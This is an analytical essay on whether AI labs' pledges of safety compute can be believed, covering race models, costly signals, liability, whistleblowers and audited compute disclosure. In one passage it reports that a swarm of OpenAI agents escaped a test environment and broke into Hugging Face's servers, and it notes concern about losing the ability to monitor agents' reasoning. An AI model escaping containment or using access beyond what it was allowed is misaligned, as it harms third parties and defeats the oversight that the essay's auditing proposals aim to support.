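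It is hard to find a public number that would show whether a lab is keeping its compute pledge. A rival's surprisingly strong model could come from diverted chips, but also from a better algorithm or more chips than anyone knew about. Frequent safety papers show that a lab is doing some safety research, but reveal little about the share of compute it gets. False alarms would also be unusually harmful. If labs responded to a suspected breach by diverting their own safety compute, everyone would be left with less safety research, whereas a price war between cartel members at least benefits their customers.

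### What models of AI races add

The payoffs so far are invented. Economists have tried to derive them from assumptions about how labs compete. Several of their models support the skeptics, though in some the skeptics' conclusion is partly built into the assumptions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety because the first AI is so valuable. More teams, more enmity between them, or better information about one another's capabilities can make disaster more likely. Knowing a rival's capabilities is different from knowing whether it kept a promise, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of openness helps. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a later model in which revealing capabilities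 reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

Jensen and his coauthors' own model comes closest to a compute pledge, because each lab buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total performance. In the main version, each lab also has its own chance of causing a disaster, which safety compute reduces. A disaster wipes out the prize and does further harm to everyone.

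Suppose two identical labs in this model agree to move half of their performance compute to safety. Their chances of winning stay even and both become safer, so both would gladly sign. But with half as much compute in performance, adding a chip there improves a lab's odds about twice as much as before, while extra safety compute is worth less because the lab is already safer. Each lab therefore wants to move chips back, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

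Plentiful chips don't necessarily make labs safer either. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely whenever θ > α/β. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The labs in this model have full information about one another and choose once, at the same time, so none can retaliate. Jensen and colleagues also concede that there is far less evidence on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

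The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a single decision. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for them, presumably because a firm that holds back still faces the disaster its rivals might cause. The paper lists commitment devices among the policies that can help in some environments, which suggests that the difficulty is in making a commitment binding.

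### How large the temptation might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the temptation to break a common pledge. In the model, three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe summed over the whole period, and a reduction of 1 percent means a drop of 0.01 in that sum.

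If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent, which would make up for getting their payoffs a month later. A lab choosing for itself would require 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 makes up for the lost time, another 0.5 arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 is the value of a month's head start in the contest for the prize. If all three slowed to the pace that is best for them jointly, each would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt a common research share would not hold.

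If one lab kept the pledge anyway, its two rivals would cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its research share.

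These figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, so the model can't be evidence that labs race. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, a racing lab demands about 7 times as much safety per month of delay as the common rule requires, instead of 33 times. Each lab also keeps the same share throughout and can't react to the others, so the model excludes the reply from repeated play by assumption.

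A promise about safety compute can also fail to reassure a rival even when every lab keeps it. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. But racing then looks less dangerous, so the labs raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. No real company would go that far, and the labs do so only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Still, a rival that verified a lab's safety share could not conclude that the lab had slowed down.

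### Labs that can respond to each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that react to what they see as they decide when to stop developing for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a fixed limit in every equilibrium. If they find out slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which they race forever and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first keeps losing ground and stays exposed to the danger until its rival notices.

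Faster news also has a drawback, because it tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. When trust in the rival is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, and when it is high, some coordination is guaranteed. A pledge that raised trust could therefore be very valuable, but a firm that never meant to stop would gladly make the same pledge. Stopping is permanent in this model, whereas a lab can cut its safety share again next quarter.

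*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger appears when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the risk from getting ahead is low, firms won't continue to keep pace with safety, and racing is an equilibrium. If the risk is intermediate, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt.

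The paper then assumes that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models. At intermediate risk, and provided the maximum danger is low enough, pacing survives only if the delay between progress and deployment is short, because a firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. The skeptics are right about secrecy in this case, but prompt disclosure of internal progress could fix the problem.

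At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay, because racing ahead is a bad idea even for a firm that no one can see. This is the clearest exception to the skeptics' argument, although mutual racing is also an equilibrium when progress is hidden. The exception depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model fits a promise to slow down better than a promise to fund safety research. The second is that both firms know how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. Real labs disagree about that, and one that privately thinks the danger is small would still want its rivals to believe it was worried.

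## The case that a pledge can be believed without inspection

The skeptics assume that a lab loses nothing by making a pledge and nothing by breaking one. If either assumption is wrong, a rival may learn something from the pledge without seeing inside the lab's data centers. Inspection deters cheating only because a lab caught cheating could lose money, partners or its reputation, and a lab can put all of those at risk in other ways.

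In a 2024 essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage called it urgent to find ways for AI developers to show that they are benign. By this he means that they pose no significant danger to third parties. He expects developers who can't show this to one another to cut corners on safety so that nobody takes advantage of them. He also thinks it is inherently hard to show, because AI has so many uses and because the evidence may expose trade secrets or weaken security. He proposes combining auditors and arms-control methods with rewards for whistleblowers.

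### Why the cost has to fall unevenly

The economist Michael Spence explained in the 1970s how a difficult act can carry information. Employers can't see which applicants are able. But if able people find a degree easier to earn, they are the ones who will get one, and employers can infer their ability from the degree even if the course taught them nothing.

Suppose a lab gains 10 if its rivals believe its pledge, and some public step costs 6 to a lab that means to keep the pledge and 12 to one that means to divert the chips. The honest lab comes out 4 ahead by taking the step. The diverter would end up 2 behind, so it does nothing, and a rival who sees the step can infer that the lab is honest. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of lab behave differently. With B for the value of belief and c for the cost of the step, it requires

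c(honest) < B < c(diverter).

If the step cost both labs 6, both would take it, and if it cost both 12, neither would. The rival would learn nothing in either case. So even a very expensive signal is uninformative if a cheater can afford it as easily as an honest lab.

In the 1950s, Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has good reason to expect a fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a promise in front of their own voters. They sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

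Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief that uses four kinds of cost. They differ in when the company pays and in whether keeping its word makes any difference to the bill. The examples here are for a compute pledge:

| | Same cost whether or not it keeps the pledge | Lower cost if it keeps the pledge |
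|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: giving chips away | Reducible cost: a deposit that it can earn back |
| Paid later | Installment cost: running a chip accounting system every year | Tied hands: a fine, or lost customers |

The chip accounting system is one of the brief's own examples. It would cost money to run, but a rival would surely care more about the records it produced, and records are a form of inspection. The brief also credits Anthropic with a costly signal that needed no records. The company held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similarly capable, giving up early sales. Even then, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for how good the unreleased model was. The brief warns that companies may judge such costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. That is a problem because the signal works only if its audience knows roughly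 what it cost.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find a deeper problem with sunk costs. They ask how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that an aggressive country gains more from a false assurance than a restrained country gains from a true one, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained country would accept.

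Whether this objection applies depends on which of the two games the labs are playing. In both, labs that distrust each other race and get 1 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that wins its rival's trust gets 3 if it keeps its word, a gain of 2, and 4 if it diverts, a gain of 3. No sunk cost can separate the two types, because a diverter would accept any cost that a keeper would. In the stag hunt, the keeper gains 3 and the diverter only 2, so a lab that publicly burned 2.5 would show that it meant to cooperate. Burning money can therefore work in the stag hunt even though talk fails, but only if the rival already believes that the lab's payoffs are those of a stag hunt, which is much of what the rival wanted to know.

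Tied hands can work in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, diverting beats keeping by exactly 1, whatever the other lab does, so a penalty of more than 1 makes keeping the better choice. If outsiders discover a breach with probability q and the penalty is F, the condition is

qF > 1.

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is two and a half times the largest payoff in the table. A large enough penalty can make up for weak detection, but no penalty works if there is no chance of discovery. In the prisoner's dilemma, both labs have to be bound, since a lab that binds itself alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4. In the stag hunt, binding one lab is enough, because once it is certain to keep its promise, the other does best by keeping its own.

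### Giving the compute away

A lab could give chips, or credits for using them, to an outside organization that does safety research. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition that a signal be a greater burden to dishonest senders than to honest ones. A lab that already planned to spend 5 percent of its compute on safety loses control over the work and perhaps some of the work's usefulness, while a lab that would have diverted the compute loses chips it wanted for capability research.

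A recipient outside the company can log in and see whether the compute has arrived, which undercuts the skeptics' premise that no outsider can check the promise. A contract that specified H100-hours per quarter, with damages for any shortfall, would also give the recipient a reason to complain and a court a definite term to enforce.

Nvidia's 2026 pledge of $50 million a year in compute for UK researchers has roughly this form. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $50 million pays for about 1,900 chips running all year, or about 0.1 percent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The researchers will notice if the compute doesn't come. But Nvidia makes most of its money by selling chips, and people who learn to work on its hardware may become customers, so the gift is a poor guide to how much compute a lab in a race would give up.

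A transfer also shows only the compute that the lab gives away. A lab that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety could give 5 percent to an outside body and cut its own safety teams to 1 percent. The recipient would truthfully confirm receiving the 5 percent, but total safety research would be the same as before, or worse if the outsiders couldn't study the lab's unreleased models. A rival still wouldn't learn how the lab was using the other 95 percent.

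### Deposits and charters

A deposit avoids the problem with sunk costs because a lab gets the money back only if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider such reducible costs among the more promising signals, though they concede that escrow is almost untried for this purpose and that the gains from cheating may far exceed any deposit.

At $3 an hour each, a tenth of a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $4.5 billion a year. A deposit would have to be at least that large to offset the rental value of the diverted chips, and larger if the lab also hoped for a head start, the source of most of the temptation in Gan's model. Some labs could afford this. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026),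 although it also had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within a year.

Someone would still have to decide whether to return the deposit. If the lab got it back unless an accuser proved a breach, a low chance of discovery would weaken the deposit just as it weakens a fine. The contract could instead make the lab forfeit the deposit unless it proves that it kept the pledge. The lab would then have a reason to open its records to an arbiter, because it would want to recover the $4.5 billion, but this would be inspection at the lab's own request.

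A company charter can bind managers who never made the promise. This matters because a company's intentions change when the people running it do, a problem Patell and Guest call type shift. For example, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left within a year of announcing the pledge of 20 percent of compute.

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in writing its aims into its structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Through a holding company, the seven founders own a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. If the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic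 AI Incident*.

Outsiders can read these rules in a public filing, but they can't read a compute budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The rules also determine who runs the company but let those people decide how to use its chips. A charter could set a minimum share of compute for safety, and directors could demand the usage logs, but a rival would then have to trust the directors.

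Current and former OpenAI employees doubted such arrangements in a June 2024 open letter, quoted in a California Assembly analysis. They wrote that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. A charter could also bind a company too tightly. Brundage acknowledges that a decisive signal may require giving up more flexibility than a company will accept. A lab with a fixed safety share in its charter couldn't easily adjust if chips ran short or its safety researchers needed less compute than expected.

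### Liability for false statements

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes it risky for companies to make some false statements about AI safety. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, their management of them, or their compliance with the framework.

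A lab could give a compute pledge legal force by writing it into the framework, because falling short would then be a violation in itself. If the lab only announced the pledge, the law would probably reach false reports more easily than broken promises. A report that a company spent 20 percent last quarter is true or false when the company makes it. But a company that breaks a promise to spend 20 percent over four years may have meant it at the time, and SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The rule against false statements may also discourage companies from reporting what they actually spend, since they can avoid the risk of a false report by giving no figure.

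A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rival would see the change, so the law is more useful against secret breaches than against open retreats like Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

The fines under SB 53 are very small. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. At $3 per chip per hour, $1 million pays for 1 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet for about 20 hours. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said the law requires a company to choose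 its own safety plan and then be honest about it.

The embarrassment may well do more damage than the fine. The lawsuit may too, since the attorney general could use it to demand internal records. This would allow inspection after the fact, but only if someone gives the attorney general a reason to sue.

Securities law involves far larger sums. In the United States, regulators and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements that would matter to investors. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion, The Tech Portal reports. If a scandal over a false safety figure took 1 percent off that value, shareholders would lose $11 billion, or 11,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to CNA's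 *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

However, securities law protects investors, who may welcome a broken pledge. If a lab secretly moved chips from safety research to a product that sold well, its shares might rise, and shareholders who had lost nothing would have little basis to sue. A regulator would not need to show a loss, but would still have to show that the false statement mattered to investors. The legal threat looks most serious for a lab whose neglect of safety leads to an expensive accident, but by then it is too late for a rival to make much use of learning that the pledge was broken.

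Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" and warns that the returns are unclear, but doesn't say how much the company spends on it. Anthropic published its estimate of 6 percent of research compute separately. A lab that wanted rivals to believe its figure could include it, along with the method used to calculate it, in its securities filings every quarter. Rivals could reasonably give it more weight there than in a blog post.

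### What staff and customers would do

Employees are the audience most likely to care. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of everyone working at the leading labs. Those people have other offers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November and later joined another competitor, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts.

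Neither departure need have been about compute. But if Leike was right that the Superalignment team was an effective retention tool, OpenAI presumably lost some of that benefit once researchers stopped believing in it. Before that, OpenAI apparently kept both the researchers and the chips for most of a year. A lab that expects the next year to be decisive might accept the later loss.

There is less evidence that customers punish companies for breaking safety promises. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, and its revenue in the third quarter was 47 percent higher than in the second. CNA reports that nearly 12,000 organizations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Sales might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the commitment, but a competitor seeing these figures would not conclude that breaking a safety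 promise is ruinous. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about voters, who may not want to punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when their own country gains from it.

### Papers as evidence of effort

Labs publish a good deal of safety research, and outsiders can count it. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of publications. He used a language model to classify each item, from its title alone, as safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, while at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, it fell steadily.

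Finke doesn't take the result as a measure of effort. A blog post differs from an entry in an index, and he suggests that Anthropic's capability staff may simply have become more vocal. Readers raised more serious objections in comments on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site that the count missed. Another wrote that no lab publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, and that Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because it publishes a lot of ordinary science.

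Counting papers can greatly overstate a lab's share of safety work if the lab keeps capability work secret. Suppose a lab finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the capability ones. Half of its papers are about safety, but only a tenth of its projects are. The lab could raise the share of safety papers to 100 percent by publishing no capability research, which a lab in a race might want to do anyway.

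*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Paper counts are very fakeable, since a short paper that used almost no compute counts as much as one that used a million GPU-hours. A paper on an experiment that required a lot of compute is better evidence, because it shows that the lab used at least that much. Adding up the compute behind such papers would give a minimum for a lab's safety compute, but not the share, because the lab's total compute stays secret. It would also miss work that failed or was too sensitive to publish.

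### People who could speak up

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge came from people who had worked there. The effectiveness of legal and reputational penalties also depends on insiders, since outsiders will seldom discover on their own that a company has diverted chips.

Suppose 25 people, about as many as were on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it, know their lab is breaking its pledge, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. A penalty of 1.4 is then enough to deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of exposure drops to 22 percent and the penalty has to be 4.5. Real colleagues influence each other, so one person's silence or dismissal could affect whether all the others speak up.

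SB 53 protects some of these people. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law and who tells the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, and who knows best where the chips go, may not qualify, and the legislature dropped contractors from the provisions. Breaking a compute pledge is also a violation only if the pledge was in the framework or the company lied about it. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists,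 rival labs or private evaluators.

Brundage proposes a worldwide system of financial rewards for people who expose false claims of benign development, modeled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud. He argues that if the system worked, it would seldom have to pay, because developers would expect to be exposed and so wouldn't try to deceive anyone. He acknowledges that the rewards could also tempt people to leak valuable secrets or invent misconduct.

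In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which raised the question of where to draw the line between exposing a problem and leaking a secret. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

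He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

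OpenAI's research leaders disputed this account on October 9, writing that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement, which doesn't specify what the three did.

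Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI may have evidence that it is withholding because, as it says, it doesn't discuss individual employees. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, one of them from the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks, so its strictness about information is at least not new. None of the 2026 dispute concerned a compute pledge, but an employee deciding whether to report a broken one doesn't need to know who is right to see a risk. Three people whose work involved outside safety groups lost their jobs, and their former colleagues can't tell from any public statement which conversations were forbidden.

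The three researchers asked OpenAI to stand by its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with such monitors and would announce details within weeks. A monitor employed elsewhere would have less to lose by reporting a shortfall than an employee with a salary and equity at OpenAI, though OpenAI could still decline to renew the contract.

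## The case for audited disclosure of how companies use compute

Advocates of auditing think outsiders could start checking compute pledges now, by having an auditor test companies' own job records with access to the people who ran the jobs. They want to give competitors, investors and regulators a figure that a company would find hard to invent. They don't claim this would satisfy a hostile government.

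Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, published the most detailed plan in November 2026. A week earlier, their colleague Lifland (2026) had made the general argument for it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Under verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a company regularly reports how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor verifies the report. The group mainly wants to check promises to limit capability research, which it calls pacing, but the same reports would also show how much compute went to safety.

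### From job logs to a published figure

Dean and Larsen would have each company keep a database that accounts for all its compute. Every workload gets an entry with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
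| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | The account, the model, the amount of text, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the workloads it monitors |

The log also keeps transcripts for everything except R&D, unless the company has promised a customer not to retain them. It links related jobs because AI agents now start a lot of work themselves. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a model and the agent launches fifty experiments, an auditor without those links would have to guess what each experiment was for.

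The company then converts its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it runs safety research for 100 hours on an old chip and capability research for 100 hours on a chip three times as fast. By raw hours, safety gets half the compute, but after conversion it gets a quarter. The conversion ratio is open to dispute, because one chip may be three times as fast as another at training and only twice as fast at serving customers. At a ratio of two, safety's share would be a third. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

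Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A job counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This rule makes it harder for a company to report a large safety share.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, the idle share is 7 percent, compared with 4 percent for non-capability research. If an auditor took the idle figure on trust, the company could use it to hide more compute than its whole safety program uses.

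Finally, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the overall allocation, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at it, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

That sample could catch a good deal of mislabeling. If 5 percent of the compute labeled non-capability is really capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 draws lands on it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. At 10 percent the chance is 96 percent, and at 1 percent it is 26 percent. To report a much bigger safety share, a company would have to mislabel far more. If the imaginary company relabeled 10 points of capability work as non-capability research, on top of the 4 points already there, about 21 of the 30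 sampled projects would really be capability work.

But sampling a mislabeled project only helps if someone recognizes that it is mislabeled. Suppose 10 percent of the category is mislabeled. If the published descriptions are so vague that readers spot only one in ten of the mislabeled projects they see, the chance of catching at least one drops from 96 to 26 percent. So the auditor would need to see the code and data behind each description. Sampling also can't detect jobs that were never logged.

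Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for misreporting, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect this to lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

### What the auditor has to establish

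According to Lifland, verification requires the auditor to confirm both that the visible compute went where the company says it did and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. A company could pass the first test while running a secret project in another building.

Ordinary business records give the auditor fairly good evidence of whether the log covers all the company's compute. Chips arrive with invoices, cloud providers send bills, and accountants already check what a listed company spends on data centers. If a company has paid for 500,000 chips and its log covers 450,000, the company has to explain the difference. These records are weaker evidence about compute that a partner provides under another name, or that the company gets in return for something other than money.

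Lifland argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development needs this kind of accounting, even one that never mentions compute. Suppose companies agree to wait three months before using a new model for their own research. An auditor would have to check that no internal job is running the model, and that nobody is doing the research through the version sold to customers and bringing the results back in. The company could run the model on any chips the auditor can't see. The same reasoning applies to a rule that every agent must be watched by a monitor. In places Lifland softens the claim from "necessary" to "highly desirable", which seems right, because a company that only wants to show it has tested a released model can do so without disclosing how it uses its compute.

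He also thinks it would be a mistake to count only the big training runs. If a company delays those but keeps experimenting, it builds up better methods that it hasn't used yet. Capability could then jump when the training run goes ahead, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. This is a reason to log the thousands of small experiments too, even though they are much harder to classify than a training run that fills a data center for months.

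Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think additional auditing measures might limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. An error of that size would matter much more for a promise about a small safety share than for a cap on capability research. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

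The weak points are work missing from the log, work done on someone else's computers, and work logged under the wrong label. Dean and Larsen worry most about the last two, because a company can drift into them without anyone telling an explicit lie. For example, a manager who knows that the safety share is low will tend to see safety value in a borderline project. They therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either. They also mention conspiracies that the leadership knows nothing about, which a chief executive's signature would not prevent.

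The scheme therefore looks more useful for some promises than for others. A company that doesn't plan to cheat and wants competitors to know it could start publishing reports next quarter. The first reports would contain mistakes, but rivals would learn a lot from them, including which categories nobody can apply consistently. The basic version would probably not stop a company that thought cheating for six months would win it the race.

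### Evaluators inside the company

If a log shows that a job labeled "evaluation" ran for three weeks, someone still has to ask why it took that long. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to the regulatory supervisors who work among the staff of some banks.

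Amodei published the essay in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the idea regardless of what others did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

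Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those at the bottom and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is currently in the bottom tier, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

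The auditor's right to publish without the company's permission would matter a great deal for a compute pledge. If permission were required, a company that missed its target could refuse it. Rivals who saw no report would suspect this had happened, since a company that met its target would give permission, but the report might only be delayed.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. A company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown than by letting six outsiders read its internal documents, so its support is weak evidence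 that it would accept evaluators.

### What companies have signed

The companies have made a vaguer promise together. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same safeguards, and an independent board committee should receive both sets of reports.

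None of the four layers includes reporting on how a company divides its compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test anything, and leaves the signatories to work out standards at regular meetings. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

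Still, the accord gives supporters of auditing a starting point. Six companies have accepted in principle that an outsider should check their safeguards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The companies could choose to make compute disclosure one of the standards they agree on.

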